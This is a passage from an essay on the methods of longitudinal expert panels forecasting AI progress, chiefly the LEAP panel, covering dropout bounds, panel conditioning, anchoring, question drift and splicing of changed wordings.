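The gap between the two always equals the share of panelists who are missing. A panel of 10,000 with the same dropout rate would have the same 30-point gap, because adding respondents reduces only random error.

Bounds this wide may not show whether agreement rose or fell. If 30 of the original 100 experts agreed in the first wave, the share has changed by anything from −2 to +28 points. The missing experts' first-wave answers can narrow this range. Suppose 12 of the 30 missing experts agreed in the first wave, and it seems safe to assume that no more than six of the 30 have since switched sides. Then between 6 and 18 of them agree now, and the share among the original 100 is between 34% and 46%, a rise of at least four points. Engelberg and colleagues similarly assumed that no unseen revision to an inflation forecast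 was larger than the largest one they could observe, but their bounds were still wide.

An analyst can bound the effect of missing answers on a median without assuming a lowest or highest possible answer. If 231 of 339 experts answer, the median of all 339 must lie between about the 27th and 74th percentiles of the answers received. In February 2026, the middle half of LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a chance of 10% to 30%, with a median of 20%. If all 231 came from the original 339, and we ignore weighting, the full group's median could lie almost anywhere in that range. The economic study's median of 10% for all experts is at the lower edge of the range.

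The worst case is often far-fetched, so it also helps to ask how different the missing people would have to be to overturn a result. For example, the matched experts' estimates rose by 0.20 levels on the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI's impact by 2040. At least 204 experts answered both times, so at most 135 of the first wave's experts were missing from the comparison. Those 135 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 0.30 levels to cancel the rise, which is possible but unlikely given that they lived through the same nine months of AI progress.

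The institute could check by putting that one question to 40 randomly chosen people who left. If all of them replied, it could estimate their average revision to within about 0.3 levels. That would be precise enough to distinguish a rise like the stayers' from a fall large enough to cancel it.

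## How answering repeatedly changes the answers

Even a panel that never lost a member could give a distorted record, because answering a question can change how a person answers it next time. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. An expert may learn about a subject because the survey made them think about it, then revise a forecast even though nothing in the world has changed. Self-anchoring has the opposite effect, hiding a real change when an expert stays too close to an earlier answer. If the organisers publish each wave's results, members may also move towards the group's answer, whether or not it is right.

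### What people learn by taking part

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys households about inflation every month and questions each respondent up to 12 times in a row. *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (Kim and Binder, 2023) found that people's forecasts for the coming year were on average 1.2 percentage points lower in the second interview than in the first, and 2.6 points lower by the twelfth. Their uncertainty, measured by the width of the middle half of each person's probability forecast, fell by 34%. New and experienced respondents can give very different answers at the same time. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, first-time respondents expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while everyone else expected 2.4%.

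Dropout or real economic news could also make later answers lower. To exclude dropout, Kim and Binder's main analysis used only people who completed all 12 interviews. To allow for news, they fitted the equation

*answer = person's usual level + effect of the date + effect of the interview number + remainder*

About 150 of the survey's roughly 1,300 respondents are new each month, so some people answer for the first time and others for the twelfth under the same economic conditions. The date term accounts for news that affects everyone, so the interview term measures the effect of taking part.

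This separation is incomplete because a person's interview number and the calendar month both rise by one each month. A steady monthly fall in everyone's expectations would therefore look like steady learning. Kim and Binder reduced the problem by treating each quarter as a single date, and other methods gave similar results. Most of the drop also came within two months of joining, whenever people joined, which supports their reading because a steady economic trend would not produce that pattern.

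The changes look like learning. Households usually overestimated inflation in these years, but their average error was 2.0 points smaller in the second interview and 4.3 points smaller by the twelfth. People who were very uncertain at first changed their answers most. Respondents' forecasts of their own earnings, which they already knew more about, changed much less. But Kim and Binder can't rule out that people kept the same beliefs and got better at expressing them as numbers. Experienced respondents would then represent public opinion better than newcomers do, whereas they would represent it worse if they had learned.

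Gautier and Montornès (2025), in *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, found a similar drop of about 2 points after a year, using more than 950,000 answers from about 100,000 people. They attribute only about half of it to better forecasting. Experienced respondents were also more likely to say that prices would stay the same, and they spread their probabilities over fewer options. Both may be signs of fatigue, but an analyst could easily mistake the narrower spread for growing confidence.

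The effect can also change direction. The University of Michigan interviews people twice, six months apart, and Kim and Binder found that inflation forecasts from the second interview were usually about 0.3 points lower than those of newcomers. They were 0.82 points lower in 1982, when inflation was falling fast, but 0.37 points higher in 2021, when inflation was rising.

Comparing one wave with the next doesn't remove panel conditioning, although the New York survey's designers had argued that it would because the mix of new and experienced respondents stays constant. When the oil price halved between July 2014 and February 2015, experienced respondents lowered their inflation forecasts by only 0.27 points. Newcomers' forecasts followed the oil price much more closely, so a survey without newcomers would have missed most of the public's reaction. Newcomers' forecasts also responded about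 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced respondents.

### How much experts might learn

Households may be an extreme case. In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) argue that social scientists should worry more about conditioning, because they usually assume that measuring people doesn't change them. Kim and Binder report that a later study of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, found significant effects on only about 12% of the core questions it examined. Chance alone would produce significant effects on about 5%.

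The effect of answering repeatedly seems to depend on the subject of the question. *Moderators of Panel Conditioning in Sensitive Questions* (Burgard, Kasten and Bosnjak, 2019) reports the first results of a meta-analysis, which found larger effects for questions about knowledge than for other types. Prior knowledge and the gap between interviews may also matter. Kim and Binder examined a quarterly survey of company executives, whose first inflation forecasts were more accurate than those of households. After six months, the executives' forecasts had fallen by only 0.20 to 0.33 points, compared with about 2.2 points in the New York survey.

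Gautier and Montornès cite work by Clements showing that members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters report less uncertainty after repeated participation. If AI experts' forecast ranges narrow over several years, organisers can't assume the future has become easier to predict.

None of these studies questioned AI experts, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. LEAP's members know far more about AI than most households know about inflation, which should limit what they learn from the survey. But few are experts on every subject it covers. An economist may never have thought about mathematics benchmarks, or a computer scientist about electricity demand, before taking the survey. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge that showing everyone the same background material makes forecasts less independent and could create "echo chambers".

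LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, which gave members time to forget their earlier answers. But the panel had run six other surveys about AI in between, and thinking about AI every month could explain some of the experts' upward revision. The public's much smaller rise is evidence against this as the main cause, since the public received the same surveys and presumably had more to learn. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the public spent less time on each survey and may have absorbed less.

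### Staying close to an earlier answer

Professional forecasters don't always revise a forecast when new information arrives. In *Inattentive professional forecasters*, Andrade and Le Bihan (2013) found this among members of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and also found that members disagreed with one another when they did update. An earlier version of the paper (2010) estimated that about 20% of them were inattentive to new information each quarter.

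The effect on a yearly panel would depend on whether the same people are inattentive each time. If a random fifth of forecasters missed the news each quarter, only about one in 600 would miss it four times in a row, but if the same fifth always missed it, a fifth of the answers would be out of date in every wave. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, since Andrade and Le Bihan also found that forecasters differ in how often they update.

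Forecasters may leave a forecast unchanged even when their beliefs have changed. *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, the Barcelona School of Economics' summary of research by Isaac Baley and Javier Turén, describes why professionals may hesitate to publish a revision. They may have to update a model and justify the new figure to supervisors or clients, and frequent changes can make them seem indecisive. These deterrents should be weaker for a panel member who answers privately, but writing a new explanation still takes effort.

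Organisers could make self-anchoring worse by showing members their earlier answers. Survey researchers sometimes do this, and call it dependent interviewing. It works well for facts such as a person's occupation, because it prevents false changes when someone describes the same job in different words. With a forecast, a reminder could reduce careless variation, but it could also discourage a revision that the evidence supports.

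In exercises that let people revise an answer they have just given, most leave it unchanged. Participants kept roughly nine answers in ten in the medical trial of the real-time Delphi and in the first year of the Waterloo tournament. Neither had a comparison group that answered again without access to its earlier figures. Participants may have been anchored to those figures, or they may have seen no good reason to change them.

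### Why small revisions don't prove anchoring

Good forecasters also make small revisions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people in the geopolitical tournament that identified the first superforecasters. They forecast independently and could update whenever they liked. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average on each habit. Brier scores here run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

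| Habit | Low value | Predicted score | High value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of an update | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the previous one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly lower accuracy, except among superforecasters working in teams.

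People who made small updates had much more accurate first forecasts, which left them little to correct. The link between small updates and the accuracy of last forecasts was only about a third as strong. Frequent updating had no clear relationship with the accuracy of first forecasts but a strong one with the accuracy of last forecasts, as people who kept checking the news improved over time.

Atanasov and colleagues also simulated the effect of making everyone's updates larger or smaller. Increasing every update by 20 to 30% would have improved final scores by only 0.3%. So forecasters updated slightly too little on average, but the best forecasters' small updates were not a sign of stubbornness.

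The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training in probability. According to Scientific American, the trained group then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and forecast more accurately. The training improved accuracy, but smaller steps alone might not have, because participants also learned to start from base rates and combine conflicting evidence.

The results apply only partly to an expert panel on AI. Half of the tournament's questions were open for 81 days or less, and participants decided when to update. A panel's organisers set the dates, so the number of updates is a poor measure of a member's diligence.

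The size of a revision is ambiguous for a more basic reason. Let *k* be the excess weight that an expert puts on an earlier answer. Then

*revision = (1 − k) × (answer the evidence warrants − earlier answer)*

Suppose an expert raises a forecast from 30% to 34%. If the evidence warranted 34%, *k* is zero and the expert has responded perfectly. If it warranted 60%, *k* is about 0.87 and the expert has ignored most of the evidence. The revision is four points in both cases, so an analyst can't estimate *k* without knowing what the evidence warranted. Analysts can infer this on average from many questions with known outcomes, as in the tests for underreaction, but forecasts for 2040 don't have outcomes yet.

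The same uncertainty applies to LEAP's repeated question. Most experts and superforecasters stayed close to their first answers, but nine months of news may not have justified a larger change.

### Reading the panel's results

LEAP members forecast alone, without teams or debate, which limits their direct influence on each other within a wave. Murphy and colleagues chose this format partly because debate had generally failed to settle disagreements in one of the institute's earlier tournaments. But soon after each wave, the institute publishes a report with the group's forecasts and examples of the reasons behind them, so members can read it before they answer a repeated question. By then the figures may be months old, unlike the live feedback in a real-time Delphi.

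One LEAP question asks whether AI will solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In 2025, many members with low forecasts pointed out that the prize's rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award. They argued that this made the question's early dates almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. Someone who learned of the rule from the published report might sensibly lower their forecast without changing their view of AI. An analyst who saw only the numbers could misread the change as growing doubt about AI.

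Published figures can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a panel's average is 20% in the first wave and the organisers publish it. Major news then raises every member's private estimate by 20 points, to an average of 40%, where it stays. If members put a fifth of the weight on the last published average, they will report an average of

*0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%*

In the third wave, panelists will put the same weight on the published 36% and report 39.2%. The recorded estimates therefore rise over two intervals, although all the news came in the first. If panelists instead anchored equally strongly on their own previous answers, the averages would be identical.

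The spread of the answers can help distinguish social influence from self-anchoring. If each member moves a fifth of the way towards the group, the standard deviation of their answers shrinks by a fifth, whereas self-anchoring leaves the distance between optimists and pessimists intact. Analysts should measure the spread of the whole group, not just follow the members who gave extreme answers, because regression to the mean pulls extreme answers towards the middle even if nobody reads the results, but leaves the overall spread about the same. A smaller spread does not prove social influence, because shared news can also bring experts' answers closer together.

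Some questions ask panelists to predict the panel's own opinion. In wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition based on outperforming human professionals at non-physical work. The median expert answered 80%. Forecasters have good reason to consider the panel's published views on this question, since they are direct evidence of how the panel will settle it.

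### Separating these effects from real change

Organisers can estimate the total effect of membership by questioning a fresh comparison group in every wave. This is the same kind of refreshment sample that can reveal distortion from dropout. If newcomers resemble the original members as they were on joining, then

*change among members = (newcomers now − members when they joined) + (members now − newcomers now)*

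Suppose members' average forecast has risen from 30% to 36%, while newcomers' average is 40%. The real rise is 10 points, from the members' original 30% to the newcomers' 40%. Membership has lowered answers by four points, the gap between members and newcomers now. Such comparisons need large groups. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between 200 members and 100 newcomers has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a four-point effect would be only just distinguishable from chance.

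A 2019 AI survey came close to this design. Zhang and colleagues questioned both returning researchers and a new sample, but they asked the two groups about different milestones, so the difference between the groups' answers can't measure conditioning. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of LEAP's first repeated question includes no newly recruited comparison group.

Some analysts use only newcomers' answers. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) did this with the New York survey because experienced respondents no longer represented the public. After this and two other corrections, the survey's year-ahead inflation forecast matched the 5 to 6% found in other surveys. But this method leaves only about one answer in nine, and analysts can't track how individuals change their minds, which is the main reason to run a panel.

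Rotating membership keeps both kinds of information. Some members leave on a schedule and new ones replace them, so every wave contains people with different amounts of experience. Kim and Binder's analysis depends on this mix. LEAP's original members all started in summer 2025, so they gained experience at the same time, and comparing them with one another can't separate the effect of experience from that of nine months of AI progress. Kim and Binder suggest recruiting more newcomers in each wave than the panel needs and inviting only some of them back. The rest would serve as a fresh comparison group.

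To isolate self-anchoring, organisers can show a random half of the members their earlier answers. Suppose the members who don't see theirs raise their forecasts by an average of six points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the other half also raise theirs by six points on average, but with a standard deviation of eight, the reminder has only removed noise. If they raise them by three, it has also halved the average revision. With 130 people in each half, the standard error of that three-point difference is about 1.5 points, so the difference would be just detectable. News can't explain it, because both halves have seen the same news. The experiment would still underestimate self-anchoring, because some members who aren't shown their earlier answers will remember them.

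A similar experiment could measure the influence of published results. The organisers would choose some questions at random, withhold their results until members had answered again, and compare revisions on those questions with revisions on the rest. Showing the results to only half of the members would work less well if the other half could find them online.

LEAP has begun to run a different kind of experiment. Murphy and colleagues report testing the default values in the forecasting interface and the order of answer options, and they plan to vary the wording and order of questions. They also plan to tell members how accurate their past forecasts were and study how this affects later ones. That feedback could condition the panel. If everyone receives it at once, it will be hard to separate the revisions it causes from responses to new developments in AI, so the institute would learn more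 by giving it to a random half of the members first.

Varying the gap between repeats would show whether being asked a particular question has a lasting effect. The organisers could ask everyone a question at the start and again after 12 months, and also ask a random half after six months. At the final wave, both halves would have lived through the same year and spent the same time on the panel, so any systematic difference between their answers would come from one half having also answered the question at six months.

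## Keeping questions comparable as AI changes

Tests for the effects of answering the same question repeatedly assume that its meaning hasn't changed since the first wave. But questions about AI can change meaning quickly, because they refer to things that AI changes, such as what a skilled professional can do or which mathematics problems are hard.

### Four ways an unchanged question can drift

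"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed threshold, and people may raise or lower theirs as systems improve. In wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to prevent this by tying part of its definition to a fixed year. An AI system had to outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, "based on 2025 performance", on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Without the date, the standard would rise as professionals got better tools. If an accountant with AI assistance did twice as much work in 2035 as in 2025, a system that could do the work of two 2025 accountants would only match one accountant in 2035.

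The definition also caps the system's running cost at five times the cost of equivalent human labour, but doesn't specify a date for that labour cost. If AI halved accountants' pay, the cap would halve too, and a system that had qualified could stop qualifying even though neither its abilities nor its price had changed. The scenarios in LEAP's first wave avoided this problem by using the salary of a professional in 2025. A footnote to the wave 8 results describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone who repeats the question needs to know which definition the panelists saw.

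The measure can also change, or stop registering progress. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems on which the best AI system scored 19% when LEAP first asked about it. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and that 23% of experts expected at least 90%. Once scores are close to 100%, forecasts can hardly rise, however fast experts think AI is advancing. The benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, has since added a harder tier of problems. If a system solved 60% of 300 old problems and 10% of 50 new ones, its overall score would fall from 60% to 53% even though its ability had not changed. LEAP's question covers only the original three tiers, so the new tier does not affect it.

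In another LEAP question, panelists forecast the best models' average score on a group of benchmarks. The question lists three benchmarks, but the baseline averages four scores because FrontierMath's hardest tier counts separately. The baseline for the best proprietary models is 30%. Without the hardest tier it would be 37%, so whoever settles the question will have to decide whether to count that tier separately.

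A measure based on vocabulary can become less accurate as the way people write about AI changes. LEAP asked what share of scientific papers would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, measured by searching abstracts for keywords such as "deep neural network". By then, scientists may use AI so routinely that they no longer mention it, or they may describe it in words missing from the list, so the measured share could fall while actual use rises.

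Organisers sometimes have to correct the baseline they showed participants, as the institute did when it raised its figure for work hours assisted by generative AI from 2% to 4.1%. The question's background text also gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, whose midpoint is about 3.4%, so a careful reader had two starting points. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. With the corrected baseline, an expert who had reached 18% by multiplying the original baseline by nine would answer 37%, one who had added 16 points would answer 20%, and one who had estimated the 2030 level directly would still answer 18%.

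Participants also saw a wrong total for 2024 employment in a group of blue-collar occupations, 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. The growth rate shown with it, 2.67%, was correct, but anyone who calculated the rate from the totals would have got 11%.

A baseline can go out of date during a wave. Three days before wave 8 closed, a new result from METR doubled the baseline for the length of software tasks AI can complete, bringing it close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert forecast for the end of 2026. A later comparison should separate the answers given before and after that date.

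The fourth kind of drift comes from changes in respondents' own standards. In a 2025 poll, 6% of US adults said they used AI for companionship every day, but the poll did not define companionship, so respondents decided for themselves what counted. Someone who counted a nightly conversation with a chatbot in 2025 may consider it ordinary software use by 2030. Stigma may also fade, leading people to report use they once denied. The rule for settling LEAP's forecast also accepts polls that ask about "emotional support" and "social interaction", so part of any increase could come from listing more examples in the question.

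Experts' standards differ even at the same point in time. When LEAP described a future of slow AI progress, some people thought AI had already reached that level in 2025, while one critic thought the description was close to AGI. The argument that followed is the most detailed public examination of any LEAP question.

### The dispute over the progress scenarios

In the first wave, the institute described three levels that AI capabilities might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform AI, which can also write prize-winning novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end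 of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for the level of AI progress.

The average expert answered 23% for the rapid-progress scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues presented these figures in their November 2025 report as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, made three objections, the first to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, while forecasters on the public website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard argued that such an ambitious minimum could pull people's answers upward. She would have preferred a lowest scenario of near-stagnation or modest progress.

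Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the question asked only for the best match, so the slow scenario would also cover anything slower. He added that if the wording had a large effect, the answers should have conflicted with those to LEAP's other questions, many of which allowed very low answers, and he did not think they did. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect the effect of a question's wording by testing only one version. If experts had put 95% on the slow scenario, a defender could have said that they had seen through the framing, so the question could be defended whatever the result.

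She was right that only an experiment with different wordings could settle this. She pointed to an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. This case is extreme because people find tiny probabilities hard to express, and it does not show that the scenario question had a similar bias. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, said the institute was testing framing effects within the panel. The team had also tried a version with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey tires respondents, which introduces other errors.

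Bouchard also objected that the report had dropped the words "best matching". A 28% chance that slow progress is the closest of three descriptions is different from a 28% chance that everything in the description comes true. Murphy quickly agreed and promised to restore the qualification.

The third objection was that a share of panelists is not a probability. Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all will say yes if it has, and nearly none if it hasn't. So a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

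titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up this point and distinguished three questions that the report had mixed together. The table follows titotal's example of an expert who thinks rapid progress 23% likely. If progress is rapid, this expert expects a 90% chance that the panel as a whole picks "rapid", with about 86% of members choosing it. If it isn't rapid, both figures are about 20%.

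| Question | The expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel as a whole to pick "rapid"? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What share of the panel will pick "rapid"? | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35% |

The institute had asked the third question, but it described the second in a footnote and reported the answers in the main text as if it had asked the first. The best answer to the third question also depends on the scoring rule. It is the average of the possible outcomes, here 35%, if the rule uses squared errors, and the median, 20%, if it uses absolute errors.

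Working backwards from the published figure shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the share of panelists an expert expects to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *l* the share if it isn't. Then

*probability of rapid progress = (forecast share − l) / (h − l)*

Two experts could both forecast that 23% of the panel will say rapid progress has occurred, yet disagree about how likely it is. One who expects 86% of the panel to say so if it occurs, and 20% if it doesn't, must think rapid progress about 5% likely. One who expects 60% and 5% must think it about 33% likely. The forecast share equals the expert's probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when the expert is sure that the panel will be unanimous and correct.

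The institute's team defended the design by arguing that a question about the panel's future answers can be scored, so the institute can reward accuracy and compare groups, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, also argued that it is useful to ask people about their peers, because a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happens could still fairly forecast the other experts' answers. He added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that last point, but replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects a united panel and a 50% chance of rapid progress gives the same answer as someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random.

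By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, along with the announcement in *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected text, 23% is the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

Correcting the description did not fix the answers already collected. One of the panel's forecasters had misdescribed the question during the argument, and he took this as evidence that it was too confusing to be useful. If some participants gave a probability and others a share, the average mixes the two, and nobody can now separate them. A clearer version in a later wave could produce a different figure just because more people understood it. The median answer for rapid progress among LEAP's experts was 20% in both the first wave and February 2026, but this is evidence of stable opinion only if people understood both questions in the same way.

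titotal proposed splitting the question into parts. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody would score. They would then forecast the panel's most common answer, or the share of members who would agree with them if they turned out to be right. This takes longer, but it records a belief about AI separately from a belief about AI experts.

### When a future panel decides the answer

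A majority of LEAP's panelists will settle the wave 8 question about AGI. The question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, but the outcome still depends on who the panelists are when they vote.

The first-wave instructions described the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy experts. The institute said that if this mix changed significantly, it would recruit another panel with the original proportions to settle the scenario question. Classified by members' current jobs, the panel has fewer computer scientists and more economists than the instructions stated. If the professions later disagree about whether AGI exists, this difference could affect the panel's answer.

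| Profession | Members who say AGI exists | Share of panel in the instructions | Share by current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 65% | 40% | 22% |
| Economics | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Industry | 65% | 15% | 22% |
| Policy | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Whole panel | – | 52% say yes | 48% say yes |

Under a majority rule, the panel would conclude that AGI exists with the first mix of professions and that it doesn't with the second, even though AI and everyone's opinions are the same in both cases. Fixing the mix in advance removes this problem, but not the effect of turnover within a profession.

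Turnover of that kind can also make a panel look more accurate than it is. If enthusiasts stay and sceptics leave, more of the remaining members will forecast rapid progress and more will later say it happened, so the forecasts will seem to have come true. Recruiting new, independent judges for the vote would prevent the same turnover from affecting both the forecasts and the verdict on them.

Even if a panel's members stay the same, their standards may change. LEAP plans to have its members vote at the end of 2030 on which obstacles significantly slowed AI adoption "relative to popular expectations" in 2025. Members will have to remember what people expected five years earlier, and hindsight may distort their memories. The organisers could reduce this problem by saving a short, dated summary of those expectations and showing it to members when they vote.

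A vote by panelists can still be a good way to record a judgment that no statistic captures. But organisers should make clear when a forecast is about a panel vote, and keep it separate from forecasts that outside data will settle. LEAP does not try to settle its question about AI's impact on society by 2040, because the institute considers it inherently subjective.

### Ratings of democracy

Political scientists have already had this argument about another slow change, the apparent decline of democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys thousands of experts, who rate features of government such as the independence of courts and the freedom of the press. Its scores, like those of several other projects, indicate that democracy has declined around the world in recent years. AI forecasts can depend directly on such scores, as in the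 Forecasting Research Institute's question about authoritarian states among the largest economies.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) asked whether changes in the raters could explain part of the decline in democracy scores. They examined indicators that need less judgment, such as how well ruling parties do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. The experts may have become stricter. After years of news about threats to democracy, a rater might give a low score to conduct that would once have seemed normal. Little and Meng acknowledged another possible explanation, that leaders had turned to subtler methods that only expert judgment can detect. They concluded only that the available evidence did not establish a major worldwide decline, and did not claim to have shown that democracy was healthy.

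Researchers from V-Dem replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) that countable indicators cover only part of what democracy means. A ruler who controls the courts and television can hold elections on schedule and still make them unfair, and an indicator of election results may miss this. The researchers also disputed that a general drift in raters' standards explained the decline in the scores.

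Comparing countries can partly test whether scores fell because raters became stricter. If all raters had become stricter by the same amount, scores would fall everywhere, including in countries where little had happened. A fall concentrated in a few countries is harder to explain this way. But bias can also differ between countries, since raters may look hardest for decline where news coverage has led them to expect it.

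A panel on human influence over AI would face the same choice between narrow counts and broad judgments. A count of companies with human directors is objective but is weak evidence of who really decides. Experts could judge who decides, but what they mean by "decide" may change. The safest course is to collect both and measure changes in the experts' standards directly.

### Fixed cases and overlapping raters

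One method for measuring respondents' standards is the anchoring vignette, a short description of a fictional case that every respondent rates on the same scale as the real one. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed it in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. In one example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. Respondents also rated fictional citizens with varying political influence. Their ratings showed that the Chinese respondents had a lower threshold for "a lot of say", and adjusting for this reversed the ranking of the two countries.

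The same method can compare one group at two dates. Suppose a panel rates, from 0 to 10, how much control people have over decisions in large companies, and also rates a fictional company whose board discusses every AI recommendation and rejects one in five.

| | 2026 | 2031 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real companies | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| The fictional company | 6 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The fictional company is exactly the same in both years, so its lower rating must come from a change in the raters. If they apply the same standards to real companies, then

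*real change = change in the rating of real cases − change in the rating of the vignette = −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5*

Three quarters of the apparent loss of control came from a change in standards. An analyst can also use several vignettes, ranging from firm human control to almost none, to detect whether standards have shifted more at one end of the scale than the other.

The method requires people to judge the fictional and real cases in the same way, and to understand the vignette as earlier respondents did. Changes in AI make the second condition harder to meet. If a vignette describes a board that rejects one in five of an AI system's recommendations, readers in 2026 may think the board is passive, while readers in 2036 may assume the system is poor. A vignette should therefore describe the quality of the system's advice as well as the board's behaviour, and avoid products or job titles that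 will soon look dated.

Overlapping raters solve a different problem, which arises when one person replaces another. Suppose Anna rates human control at 60 in 2026 and then leaves, and Ben rates it at 55 in 2027. Control seems to have fallen by five points. But if Ben also rates 2026 and gives it 50, his ratings show a rise of five. V-Dem uses both methods. Its raters score vignettes, and some rate more than one country, which helps its statistical model put different people's scores on a common scale.

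Overlap between raters can't reveal a change in standards that everyone shares. To detect one, the same people have to judge an old case again. LEAP could ask in every wave which of its three scenarios best matches the AI of 2025. Since the AI of 2025 is fixed, a change from year to year in the share who choose "slow" or "moderate" would mean that the panel's standards had changed. Panelists' memories will fade, so the organisers should supply recordings and samples of what those systems could do.

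### A frozen core, dated definitions and splices

The simplest way to keep answers comparable is to repeat a few core questions whose wording, background text and answer scale never change, even after the organisers think of better versions. A LEAP survey has only five or six questions, so two core questions would take up at least a third of every wave. Asking them only once or twice a year would leave more room for other questions and track slow change just as well.

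Definitions in the core should refer to a stated year, as in "as reliably as a human professional in 2025". Such a standard is useful only while people can find out what it was. By 2035, many panelists will have no experience of professional work without AI. An archive of tasks, prices and work samples from 2025 would let them compare a new system with the old standard without relying on their impressions.

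Some questions will have to change anyway, because they are confusing or because a benchmark no longer shows progress. Organisers can then ask the old and new wordings in the same wave, each to a random half of the panel, and use the difference to join the two series. Statisticians call this a splice. Suppose the old wording gives an average of 40% and the new one 30%. In a later wave, the organisers ask only the new wording and get 38%. A reader who compared 40% with 38% would see a slight fall. The splice gives

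*equivalent on the old wording = 38% + (40% − 30%) = 48%*

which is a rise of eight points. But this is correct only if the gap between the wordings is still ten points, and nobody has observed the gap in the later wave. Other assumptions fit the first wave equally well. The old wording might always give answers a third higher, or the odds (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) might always differ by the same factor.

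| What stays constant | Old equivalent of 38% | Old equivalent of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The gap of ten points | 48% | 105% |
| The ratio of 4 to 3 | 51% | 127% |
| The ratio of the odds | 49% | 97% |

The choice of method hardly matters while answers stay near their starting point. When answers move far from it, the first two methods produce impossible probabilities. An analyst who expects large changes should use odds, which can't produce a figure above 100%, although the real relationship may differ from the one odds assume.

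The gap is also only an estimate. If each half of the panel has 130 people and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points. The same error carries into every later figure on the spliced series. After three such splices, the standard error from the splices alone would be about 4.3 points. Asking everyone both wordings would estimate the gap more precisely, but people might adjust their second answer to agree with their first.

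The gap between two wordings can stay steady for a while. The two ways of asking AI researchers for dates gave results 17 years apart in both 2022 and 2023. Over a decade, the organisers would have to check the gap by giving the old wording to a random part of the panel every few waves. If the old wording gave 44% when the new wording gave 38%, the gap would have shrunk to six points, and the rise on the old wording would be four points instead of eight.

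For a splice to work, organisers also need to introduce the new question while experts still disagree about the old one. If they wait until AI systems score 98% on a benchmark before adding a harder one, nearly all forecasts for the old benchmark will be close to 100%, and organisers will learn little from the overlap about how the two benchmarks are related.

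## Panel forecasts checked against what happened

Anyone can compare a forecast with the outcome if the question keeps its meaning until its target date. For a record of gradual change, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Outcomes should exceed a panel's median forecasts about half the time if those forecasts are well judged. If outcomes keep exceeding them, members will raise their forecasts after each surprise, and the record will show when experts noticed a change, which is later than when it happened. Many forecasts of AI capabilities since 2022 fit this pattern. Few forecasts of AI's effects on daily life have reached their target dates.

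### The 2022 tournament

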